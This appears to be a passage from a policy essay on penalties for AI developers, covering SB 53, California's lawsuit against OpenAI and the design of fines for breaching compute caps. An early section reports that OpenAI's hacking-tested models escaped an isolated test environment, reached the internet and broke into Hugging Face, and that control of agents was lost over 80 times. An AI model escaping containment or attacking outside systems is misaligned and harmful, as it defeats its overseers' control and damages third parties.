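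OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, only tests it believed could serve as proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

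The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and its later public case against OpenAI is about something else. The allegation does expose a weakness in SB 53, which lets developers largely write, and later change, the promises they can be fined for breaking. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets." A heavier fine for breaking a framework might improve compliance, but it would also give developers a reason to promise less or write more vaguely.

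### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

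The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The state sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Both are much older than SB 53 and apply to any business. SB 53's penalty clause still appears to be untested in court.

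The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give full details. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

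California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation proved at trial, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum, so the total again depends on how the court counts violations. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack the same way, the penalty for that attack would be $3.5 million. Counting each user who relied on a misleading safety statement could produce a far larger total.

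The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This remedy, *disgorgement*, is the only one here based on the developer's gain. Like a fine equal to the gain, it deters fully only if detection is certain. It would also be hard to calculate the profit from an unsafe test of a model that was not yet on sale. The state has asked for injunctions too. As of the November reports, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

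### Whether small fines are enough

In August 2026, before anyone had fined it, OpenAI said it would slow model development and overhaul its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Those who think small fines can be enough would cite this as evidence that companies also act to protect their reputations. OpenAI was preparing to go public and had customers and future shareholders to reassure, and a slowdown probably costs it far more than $1 million. But several things happened at once, including Alabama's investigation, so it isn't clear that reputation alone caused the slowdown.

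A developer can also face much more under general laws than the fine in an AI statute. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm allegedly done by ChatGPT when California filed its case, the Associated Press reported. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry, and attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI for information about the hack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. California mainly accuses OpenAI of making misleading public statements about safety. Laws that require developers to publish their safety plans can make such cases easier to bring, because prosecutors have more statements to compare with what the company did.

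There is also a political argument for the lower maximum. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED that SB 53 was meant to be meaningful and also something the governor would sign. Its $1 million maximum is in force, so it may do more than the $300 million maximum under SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

The argument from reputation works only for breaches that become public. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days afterwards and disclosed its part on 21 July. Because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, the episode is poor evidence that a developer would voluntarily disclose an incident nobody else had noticed. The more disclosure would damage a company's reputation, the more the company gains by keeping quiet, and a $1 million fine for silence does little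 to change that.

Lawsuits have a similar problem because they are slow. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Prosecutors may eventually win a large sum, but a developer deciding today whether to delay a model would discount that sum heavily. State offices also need staff who can follow the technical evidence. California's attorney general was still building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

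Some critics of SB 53 care more about audits than about the maximum fine. Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to prevent loss-of-control incidents. In Becker's terms, audits raise the probability of detection, but with a $1 million fine, even certain detection would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the developer. To deter more valuable breaches, audits would have to come with larger penalties or lead to other pressures, such as lawsuits.

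OpenAI has asked California to require more than reporting. According to Fortune (2026), it wants the law to require monitoring of new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The company may sincerely want these requirements, and it may also want competitors to bear the same costs.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, so a larger fine would have made no difference. The changes that cut the law's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. The fine would be up to $1 million a day, so a developer that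 hid such an incident for a year would risk $365 million.

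## Fines that rise with the size of the excess

Under a compute cap, a regulator could base the fine on the *excess*, the amount by which a developer went over it. No AI law does this yet, but regulators have long charged carmakers and power plant operators this way.

### Four schedules

Let x be the excess in units and F(x) the fine. Most fines of this kind follow one of four schedules:

- **Flat sum:** F(x) = A for any excess above zero.
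- **Constant rate:** F(x) = r × x.
- **Rising steps:** F(x) = r₁ × x up to a boundary b, then r₁ × b + r₂ × (x − b), with r₂ higher than r₁. Further steps work the same way.
- **Continuously rising rate:** for example, F(x) = k × x². The next unit then costs about 2kx, so the rate doubles when the excess doubles.

The developer in the running example can exceed its cap by up to 200 units, gains $10 million from each excess unit, and has a 50% chance of paying the fine. The table gives one version of each schedule.

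| Schedule ($M) | Fine for 5 units ($M) | Fine for 200 units ($M) | Most profitable excess (units) | Expected profit at that excess ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum of 500 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1,750 |
| 15 per unit | 75 | 3,000 | 200 | 500 |
| 5 per unit for the first 10, 15 for the next 40, then 30 | 25 | 5,150 | 50 | 175 |
| 0.1 × x² | 2.5 | 4,000 | 100 | 500 |

None of the four fines keeps the developer within the cap. At a constant rate of $15 million per unit, the expected cost of another unit is $7.5 million and the gain is $10 million, so the developer uses all the compute it has. A constant rate would have to exceed $20 million per unit to keep it within the cap. Under the stepped schedule, the developer uses every unit fined at less than $20 million and stops at 50 units. Under the continuous schedule, it stops at 100 units, where the rate reaches $20 million.

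The rate needed to deter an excess depends on the chance that the developer will have to pay the fine. If a possible repeal lowers that chance to 30%, the rate has to exceed $33 million. If the chance of detection instead rises steadily with the excess, from 50% to 90% at 200 units, even the $15 million rate makes going the full 200 units over unprofitable. The developer would still go about 42 units over, for an expected profit of $52 million.

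A constant rate is also sensitive to small errors in estimating what compute is worth. Suppose the regulator charges $21 million per unit, but a unit is worth $11 million to the developer. The expected fine is $10.5 million per unit, so the developer takes all 200 units. If the fine for x units is instead 21x + 0.1x² million dollars, the rate starts at the same $21 million and then rises, and the developer stops after 5 units. A rising rate therefore makes sense when the regulator is unsure what compute is worth, as long as the fine for the first unit is high.

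Rising rates reward a company for splitting into several. Under the 0.1 × x² schedule, one company that is 200 units over the threshold owes $4,000 million, while two companies that are each 100 units over owe $2,000 million in total. To remove this incentive, the regulator would have to add up the compute of affiliated companies.

A maximum fine limits all of these schedules. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $68 billion is $2,040 million. At $25 million per unit, the developer would reach that maximum at about 82 units, and further units would not increase the fine. The developer could then expect a profit of $980 million from the full excess, even though $25 million per unit would deter it if the fine had no maximum.

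### Clustering below the limit

The $500 million flat fine deters a small excess, but exceeding the cap by more than 25 units is still profitable. If many developers faced this fine, those that wanted between 101 and 125 units would stay at or just below the cap of 100, leaving very few slightly over it. Those that wanted more than 125 would carry on as before. Mergers also cluster below the size at which companies must report them.

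A cap that works will hold many developers exactly at the limit, so clustering there isn't a failure in itself. The trouble with a flat fine is that the first unit over the limit incurs the whole penalty. A developer that finds it is one unit over can save $500 million by slightly lowering its estimate, and compute estimates leave room for that. Under a fine of $25 million per unit, the same adjustment saves $25 million. For a large excess, the per-unit fine creates the stronger incentive to underreport. Hiding 100 of 200 excess units saves $2,500 million under the per-unit fine and nothing under the flat one. A regulator that charges by the unit therefore needs to measure the size of a breach as well as establish that one occurred.

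### The EU's charge on car emissions

The EU has charged carmakers for excess carbon dioxide emissions first at rising rates and later at a constant rate. Each carmaker has a target for the average emissions of its new cars, in grams per kilometre. Under *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), a carmaker that missed its target owed a charge for every new car it had registered that year, including cars that emitted less than the target. Until 2018 the charge per car was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. Since 2019 it has been €95 for every gram over the target.

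For an excess of E grams, where E is at least 3, the old charge per car was 5 + 15 + 25 + 95 × (E − 3), or 95E − 240. The new one is 95E. A carmaker that registers 500,000 cars would owe these amounts:

| Excess (g/km) | Bill until 2018 (€M) | Bill since 2019 (€M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 95 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 142.5 |
| 4 | 70 | 190 |
| 10 | 355 | 475 |

The change multiplied the fine by 19 for a carmaker one gram over the limit, but raised it by only a third for one ten grams over.

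The old steps also made it cheaper for some carmakers to miss the target slightly than to meet it. Suppose a carmaker has to spend €50 per car to cut its average emissions by one gram. Until 2018, it would have paid a fine of €45 per car to stay three grams over the target, instead of spending €150 to comply. It would not have exceeded the target by more than three grams, because the fine for the fourth gram was €95. In effect, its target was three grams looser than the official one. With a fine of €95 per gram from the first gram, it would comply fully.

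The EU also phased in the target itself, which applied to 65% of a carmaker's fleet in 2012 and to all of it from 2015. According to the European Parliament, this was to respect the industry's long planning and production cycles, and the low early steps probably had a similar purpose. The UK kept a constant rate after leaving the EU, and its version of *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) charges £86 per gram per car. (The EU still charges €95, but lets carmakers average their emissions over 2025 to 2027.)

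A low fine rate on the first units of compute over the limit would soften the penalty for honest estimation errors, which can be 30%. But a developer that measures accurately would treat the low-rate band as extra allowance. A regulator could reserve the low rate for developers that can document an honest error, and charge everyone else the full rate from the first unit over the limit.

### Paying the fine and making up the excess

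A fine alone lets a company choose between complying and paying. Two large pollution-control schemes remove that choice by also requiring the company to make up for the excess. Both use tradable *allowances*, each of which covers one ton of emissions.

The US Acid Rain Program limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. Under the U.S. Code, a plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) set the rate at $5,200 per ton for 2026. The fine is due without a demand from the agency. The plant must also offset the same tonnage the following year, and the EPA deducts that amount from the plant's future allowances.

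Plants must measure their emissions continuously. If a plant has no data for some period and can't otherwise satisfy the agency about its emissions, the law treats it as having run without pollution controls, so switching off the monitor doesn't help. A compute rule could similarly assume that chips with missing logs ran at full speed.

According to Power Magazine's *EPA: Power Plant Sulfur Dioxide Emissions Plunged 52% from 1990 Levels*, all 3,572 generating units in the programme held enough allowances in 2008, when the average price was $179 a ton. Even before the inflation adjustment, the fine was 11 times that price. The compliance rate in 2022 was also 100%, according to the EPA's *Progress Report* (2023).

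Under the EU's emissions trading system, a company pays a fine of €100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits without an allowance, and it must still hand over the missing allowances the next year. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* adds that the fine rises with inflation and that the names of offenders become public.

Repayment matters more here because the fine is closer to the market price. Allowances cost about €73 in April 2026, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease*. At that price, a company that is 10,000 tonnes short can comply for €730,000. If it doesn't, it pays a fine of €1 million, before the inflation adjustment, and still has to buy the allowances, for a total of €1.73 million if the price stays the same. If the price rose to €150, complying would cost €1.5 million, so a €1 million fine without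 repayment would be cheaper. With repayment, the total would be €2.5 million. The regulator doesn't have to predict the price when it sets the fine, because the company pays the fine on top of the price of the allowances.

The European Commission (2025) reported that companies responsible for over 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. National authorities fined 31 industrial installations and 11 aircraft operators for excess emissions. The system covered 8,704 installations and 393 aircraft operators that year, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025).

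Only an event outside the company's control excuses it from the fine. Two Swedish companies missed the 2007 deadline and were fined €433,120 and €1,697,320, at an introductory rate of €40 per tonne. They said they had held enough allowances but had failed to hand them over because of an internal administrative breakdown. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Billerud Karlsborg AB and Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013), ruled that this did not excuse them and that national courts could not reduce the fine. This strict rule makes the penalty predictable, but it punishes a clerical mistake as heavily as a real excess. An equally strict rule for compute would be hard to defend while compute estimates remain so uncertain.

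These compliance rates probably overstate what a similar fine would achieve under a compute cap. A power company that is short of allowances can buy more, usually for far less than the penalty. If developers couldn't trade compute allowances, a developer at its cap would have to leave its chips idle, which costs the developer in the running example $10 million per unit. Other penalties also reinforce the EU fine, including possible imprisonment in eight countries for offences involving installations.

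### The Surat trial

Surat, an industrial city in the Indian state of Gujarat, provides better evidence than power plants in rich countries, which might have complied under many kinds of rule. Surat's regulator had struggled to enforce its pollution limits. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) worked with the regulator on a randomised trial of a market for soot and dust emissions from factory chimneys.

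The regulator ordered 318 large coal-burning plants to install continuous monitors. It randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and left the other 156 under the existing rules, which limited the concentration of pollution in a plant's exhaust and relied on occasional inspections. The trial ran from September 2019 to April 2021, with a break during the pandemic, and had ten compliance periods of four to six weeks.

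Each permit in the market allowed one kilogram of emissions. Plants received 80% of the permits free and could buy the rest at auction or trade among themselves. The regulator promised to sell extra permits at a ceiling price of 100 rupees. A plant that ended a period short of permits paid twice that, 200 rupees, for every missing kilogram. Market prices ranged from 5 to 16 rupees, so the fine was at least 12 times the cost of a permit.

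To ensure it could collect fines, the regulator also required every plant to post a deposit, 200,000 rupees for most. It took any fine from the deposit, which the plant then had to top up.

Two plants fell short of permits in the first period. One emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456 and had not posted its deposit. The regulator closed it, and it reopened after two weeks, once it had posted the deposit and paid 652,000 rupees, or 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 kilograms its permits did not cover.

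Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the trial, only 66% of the same plants had met the concentration limit. Emissions were 20% to 30% lower than in the control group. The 99% figure includes extra permits that the regulator gave to plants that had been closed after the lockdown but had high estimated emissions. Without those permits, the figure is 97%.

Greenstone and colleagues attribute the high compliance to fines that were immediate, proportional to the shortfall and not open to discretion. Under the old rules, the regulator could impose severe penalties, up to closing a plant, but did so rarely and unpredictably. The trial can't separate the effect of the fines from the effects of the other changes, though. Plants in the market could trade permits, the regulator could use their monitor readings to fine them, and the regulator lowered the cap from 280 to 170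 tons a month during the trial. In an earlier trial, the monitors alone did not reduce emissions. The market's results were good enough for Gujarat to start a second one in Ahmedabad, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

A deposit would be useful for compute too, because it would protect the regulator against delay and insolvency. But at $25 million per unit, covering the full excess in the running example would take a deposit of $5 billion. A smaller deposit would secure only part of the fine, and the regulator would need another threat, as the regulator in Surat did, against a company that refused to pay the rest.

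### Charging per FLOP or per doubling

A ton is a natural unit for pollution because each ton does roughly similar damage. The right unit for compute is less obvious, because thresholds and caps are mostly powers of ten and a developer could exceed one by 10% or by a factor of 100.

A regulator could enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP on a single training run with either of two fines. The first is $100 million for every 10^24 FLOP over the cap. The second is $1 billion for each doubling of compute above the cap, with fractions of a doubling counted in proportion, so the fine is F = $1 billion × log₂(C / 10^25), where C is the training compute. Both fines are $1 billion for a run at twice the cap.

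| Training compute (FLOP) | Fine per FLOP ($M) | Fine per doubling ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 100 | 138 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^26 | 9,000 | 3,322 |
| 10^27 | 99,000 | 6,644 |

The per-doubling fine charges less for each extra FLOP as the excess grows. Going from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP costs $100 million for each extra 10^24 FLOP, but going from 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 costs only $2 million for the same amount. If the developer's gain grows in proportion to compute, the largest breaches will be the most profitable, which is what Stigler warned against. A per-doubling fine can work if each doubling brings a similar gain. If the developer has a 50% chance of paying, deterring a doubling worth $2 billion would take a fine of more than $4 billion.

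The per-FLOP fine in theory deters large breaches more strongly, but it soon exceeds what a company can pay. The $99 billion fine is more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The per-FLOP fine also makes measurement errors expensive. If a run estimated at 10^27 FLOP actually used 30% more, the per-FLOP fine would rise by $30 billion and the per-doubling fine by $379 million.

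A per-FLOP rate seems better for a yearly compute budget, because the excess is likely to be a modest multiple of the cap. For a cap on single runs, a per-doubling fine is easier to collect, but the amount per doubling would have to be high and would probably have to rise with each doubling.

### Repaying compute

Under a yearly cap, repayment could work much as it does for power plants. A developer that used 50 units too many this year would have 50 fewer next year. In the running example, this makes the $15 million rate high enough to deter overuse. For each excess unit, a developer that is caught pays $15 million and loses a unit worth $10 million the next year. Its expected cost is half of that $25 million total, or $12.5 million, which is more than the gain. Repayment lowers the rate that the fine must exceed from $20 million to $10 million per unit.

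This assumes that compute is worth as much next year as it is now. A developer racing to release a model first may value next year's units at only $4 million. The expected cost then falls to $9.5 million per unit, and breaking the cap is profitable again. A regulator could demand more than one unit back for each unit of excess, but the developer might then owe more than it could give back. Even at a one-for-one rate, a developer that used 200 extra units would have to give up its whole 100-unit allowance for two years, and it might well break the cap again instead.

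Making up an excess later makes less sense for a cap on single training runs. If a power plant emits a ton over its limit one year and a ton under it the next, its two-year total is the same as if it had emitted exactly its limit both years. A developer that trains one model above the cap and the next one below it still has the first model, with whatever dangerous capability the cap was meant to prevent. The closest equivalent to making up the excess would be to delete the model. That would remove most of the gain, but the developer would keep what it had learned from the run and any smaller models it had already trained on the large one's output.

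## Fines that rise with repeated breaches

Under a fixed fine per unit, a developer pays the same rate for its tenth breach as for its first. Many laws set higher fines for repeat breaches. New York's RAISE Act, for example, triples the maximum fine for later violations, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. There is no obvious reason for this in Becker's model, because if a fine is too small to deter, raising it from the start would prevent the first breach as well as the second. The reasons to wait for a repeat breach depend on things the model leaves out, such as a legal limit on fines or a regulator that can't tell cheating from a mistake.

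### Harrington's two groups

*Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) notes that American firms complied with pollution rules much of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw and a violator it did pursue could expect a penalty well below the cost of compliance. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington had proposed that firms comply because they also care about how the regulator will treat them later.

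In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. It inspects the strict group more often and fines violators there more heavily. In each period, a firm either pays to comply or violates the rule and risks an inspection. If an inspector catches a firm from the lenient group violating the rule, the regulator moves it to the strict group. If an inspector finds a firm from the strict group complying, the regulator returns it to the lenient group with a fixed probability.

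Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory. In one case, complying cost 200 per period and the rules were as follows.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per period | 10 | 150 |
| Result of an inspection | Violators move to the strict group | 90% of compliant firms return to the lenient group |

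The expected fine is below the compliance cost of 200 in both groups, so a firm that considered only the current period would always violate. But a firm that keeps violating in the strict group stays there and pays an average of 150 every period. If it complies, it pays 200 but has a 45% chance each period of returning to the lenient group, where violations cost only 10 on average. If the firm discounts the future by 10% per period, permanent violation has an expected total cost of 1,500, while complying in the strict group and violating in the lenient one costs about 877. The firm therefore complies in the strict group, even though compliance costs more that period than the expected fine.

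Economists call this effect *leverage*. With these numbers, a firm in the strict group would comply at any cost up to about 352, more than twice the expected fine. The leverage comes from the prospect of returning to the lenient group. If only 10% of compliant firms returned after an inspection, the total cost of complying would rise to about 1,737 and the firm would go back to violating.

This firm still violates whenever it is in the lenient group. It complies only in the strict group, where it spends about 31% of its time over the long run. Only firms with compliance costs below 10 would always comply. Under Harrington's scheme, small fines produce more compliance than a single-period calculation would predict, but a cap that nobody should ever exceed needs stronger enforcement.

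The model assumes that firms know the inspection odds, plan over an indefinite future and face the same compliance cost in every period. It also assumes that the regulator sticks to its rule and cannot simply impose larger fines, and that inspections are perfectly accurate. Cason and Gangadharan note that small errors would not undermine the two-group version, but would ruin a harsher variant with a third group that firms can never leave. That variant can reduce violations dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. A permanent blacklist would have the same problem under a compute cap, because an honest estimate can be off by 30%.

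The 114 students in the experiment followed the model only roughly. In the case above, nobody would comply in the lenient group and everybody would comply in the strict one under the model, but the actual rates were 11% and 63%. Violations increased when compliance cost more or when the chance of returning to the lenient group fell, as Harrington predicted, but the changes were gradual. A frontier developer with lawyers and analysts would probably come closer to the calculated strategy, including by violating in the lenient group.

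Heyes and Rickman explain the original puzzle differently. In their model, the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others. An AI regulator might similarly overlook late paperwork from a developer that cooperates on security. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a deal from weak enforcement.

### What a second breach reveals

Polinsky and Rubinfeld, in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (1991), give another reason to raise the fine for a second offense. In their model, people can offend up to twice, and some get an illicit benefit that the regulator can't observe and that society does not want to count as a social gain. A fine equal to the harm is too low to deter the people who get the most illicit benefit. Someone who offends again after being fined is more likely to be one of them, so a higher second fine falls mainly on people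 whom the first fine was too small to deter. Under some assumptions about the gains, however, the best second fine is equal to or lower than the first.

Stigler made the simpler point that a first offence may be an accident. A developer might exceed a compute cap once because it miscounted, but this excuse is less plausible the second time. A deliberate repeat also suggests that compute is worth more to the developer than the regulator assumed when it set the first fine.

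### Three years of the running example

Suppose the hypothetical developer is fined $15 million per excess unit for the first breach the regulator detects and $45 million per unit for any later one. With a 50% chance of detection each year, the full excess brings an expected profit of $500 million a year at the lower rate and an expected loss of $2,500 million a year at the higher rate. The developer therefore stays within the cap once the regulator has caught it.

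| Year | Chance that the developer is still breaching | Expected profit ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 500 |
| 2 | 50% | 250 |
| 3 | 25% | 125 |
| Total | 1.75 years in breach on average | 875 |

If the fine stayed at $15 million, the developer would breach in all three years and expect to make $1,500 million. Escalation cuts both the expected profit and the expected time in breach by about 42%, but it does not prevent the first breach. Complying in the first year would preserve the developer's clean record but leave only two years to exploit it. Those years are worth an expected $750 million, which is less than the developer would expect to make by breaching from the start.

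A repeat rate just above $20 million would deter if the odds of detection were certain to stay the same. The $45 million rate still deters if the chance of having to pay falls to 23%.

### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

The main empirical test of escalating penalties comes from American air pollution regulation. The EPA and state agencies classify a plant as compliant, a regular violator or a *high priority violator*. Plants with serious or repeated violations become high priority violators and face more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. A plant loses the label only after resolving every outstanding violation. A Texas refinery received it in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The next year, the refinery was fined for a minor release, and the fine was twice what it had paid for similar releases before the leak. It invested twice in pollution control and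 monitoring, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated the effects of this system. It used quarterly records of inspections, violations, fines and investments in pollution control for 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Plants were compliant in 95.6% of the quarterly records, and only 4.2% of plants ever became high priority violators. Average fines were about 13 times higher for high priority violators than for regular violators, while pollution damage was only 1.7 times higher.

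The study used plants' investment decisions to estimate how costly plants found investments, inspections, fines and the priority label. It then simulated how the same plants would respond to other penalties. If regulators collected the same total in fines but charged every violator in the same region, industry and risk category the same amount, pollution damage would rise by 164%, from $1.5 million to $4.0 million per plant per quarter. The share of plants with high priority status would rise from 1.4% to about 31%. To keep damage at its original level with uniform fines, regulators would have to raise average fines by 519%, from about $320 to $1,980 per plant per quarter.

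These results come from a model, since no regulator has run the experiment. The simulations with uniform fines also removed the other burdens of the priority label, so the 164% reflects more than the change in fines. The size of the increase in fines is uncertain too, with a 90% confidence interval of $1,465 to $6,750 for the new average. But even the low end is more than four times the original fine, so the direction of the result seems fairly secure.

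Making the escalation steeper would achieve much less. When Blundell and colleagues doubled the fines for high priority violators, total fines rose by 13% but pollution damage fell by only 3.3%. Most of the benefit came from having a stricter tier at all. Similarly, in the running example, a $45 million fine for repeat breaches prevents no more breaches than a $25 million fine if the developer's gains and odds stay the same.

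### Penalty points on driving licences

In Quebec, a driver who accumulates 15 penalty points loses their licence, and the points for each offence expire after two years. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2009) worked out how a rational driver should respond. Each new offence brings the driver closer to losing the licence, so the driver should suddenly become more careful after an offence, then gradually less careful as the points approach expiry.

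Testing this is difficult because careless drivers collect more points. In records from 1985 to 1992, when the limit was mostly 12 points, drivers with seven points were 2.65 times as likely to offend as drivers with none, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex. Beyond seven points the pattern reversed, and a driver who went from seven points to nine became 19% less likely to commit another offence. The true effect of the threat is probably larger, since drivers with nine points are likely to be worse drivers than those with seven.

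*Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety* (Chandler, 2012) compared drivers with the same number of points, some of whom were about to lose three points through expiry. Among drivers with 10 points, 12.2% of those whose points expired committed an offence in the next two months, compared with 8.1% of the others. At 14 points, the figures were 10.7% and 5.9%. Below nine points, expiry did not make drivers more likely to offend. Drivers seem to ignore the final penalty until they are close to it, and to take less care once they are further from it. In Norway, the transport research institute TØI similarly found that drivers at risk of losing their licences reduced their violations.

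The running example shows how expiry could affect compliance with a compute cap. The regulator takes two years on average to catch the developer, which then complies until its record is clean and starts breaching the cap again. If the record expires after two years, the developer is in breach half the time. If it expires after eight years, the developer is in breach a fifth of the time. A short expiry period gives the firms in Harrington's model a reason to comply, but here it mostly lets the developer breach the cap again sooner at the low rate.

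Quebec drivers also exploited the rule that points counted from the date of conviction. A driver close to the limit could contest a ticket until older points had expired, and Chandler found that convictions took three to four months longer when the driver would lose their licence as a result. A developer could use appeals to delay a higher fine in the same way. If the $45 million rate started a year after detection, the developer would breach in an average of 2.5 years out of three instead of 1.75, and its expected profit would rise from $875 million to $1,250 million. The law could prevent this by applying the higher rate from the date the regulator notifies the developer of a breach, and refunding the difference if the developer wins its appeal.

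Evidence from other countries is mixed on how long the effect lasts. Spain introduced penalty points in July 2006 without changing its fines. *Penalty-Point System, Deterrence and Road Safety* (Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas, 2018) used crash records to estimate that the number of offending drivers fell by 13.8%, with larger falls for offences that carried more points. The effect lasted for at least the two years studied. In Denmark, *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?* (Abay, 2018) found that drivers with points reduced their offences by 9% to 34%, depending on how many points they had. But *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that this improvement faded after two years, whereas a conditional suspension of the licence had a lasting effect.

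*Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo Manzano and Castro Nuño, 2012) reviewed evidence across countries and found that accidents, deaths and injuries typically fell by 15% to 20% at first, but that the gains wore off in under 18 months. The review links the fading effect to a lack of supporting enforcement. In Becker's terms, drivers may have learned that p was lower than they had feared. Frontier developers would probably learn this sooner, because each would know how closely the regulator had examined its own training runs.

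### How EU law counts repetition

The European Commission's 2006 guidelines on competition fines let it increase the basic fine by up to 100% for each earlier infringement. The increase applies when a company continues or repeats the same or a similar infringement after the Commission or a national authority has ruled against it. A company with two earlier rulings could face up to three times the basic fine. The guidelines set no expiry date for old infringements, but the total fine cannot exceed 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding business year.

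The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, raises the maximum fine for repeat infringements. The Commission can fine a platform company up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a first infringement, and up to 20% if the company commits the same or a similar infringement in the same service within eight years of an earlier decision against it. After three such decisions in eight years, the Commission can open an investigation into systematic non-compliance. If it finds that the company has also maintained or strengthened its market position, it can impose structural remedies, such as the sale of part of the business, or temporarily ban certain acquisitions.

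Raising the maximum for repeat breaches matters when fines are large. In the running example, the fines for the full excess are $3,000 million for a first detected breach and $9,000 million for a repeat. If the developer has a turnover of $68 billion, the AI Act's maximum would cut both fines to $2,040 million. The fine would not rise for a repeat breach, and the developer would profit from breaching every year. The Digital Markets Act's limits would be $6,800 million for a first breach and $13,600 million for a repeat, so the regulator could impose both fines in full. The competition guidelines would allow the regulator to double the first fine to $6,000 million, which is enough to deter a second breach.

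### Applying escalation to frontier AI

Harrington's scheme helps a regulator that has too few inspectors for the number of firms. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derived a version that needs fewer inspections, in which the regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and releases them only after they pass an inspection. With only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator has less need to limit inspections. It could examine all of them as closely as it would examine a repeat offender, and escalate only the fines.

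Large training runs are also rare. A driver in Quebec gets an average of 2.4 points per offence, so losing a licence takes about six offences in two years. A developer might train only a few models near a cap in that time. If a serious penalty required several breaches, a developer could finish a whole generation of models before facing one, so the strict tier would have to start after a single breach.

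Escalating penalties keep fines down partly by being lenient on first offences. When Blundell and colleagues simulated fines equal to the full pollution damage, the share of regular violators fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, while the share of high priority violators barely changed. That policy required average fines 173 times higher than the existing ones, so regulators may have good reason to accept more minor violations. A refinery can repair a valve and stop the leak, but a higher fine for a developer's next model does nothing about a dangerous first one. The first fine for breaching a compute cap should therefore be high enough to deter on its own. A low first fine makes more sense for a reporting duty, because a late document can still be filed.

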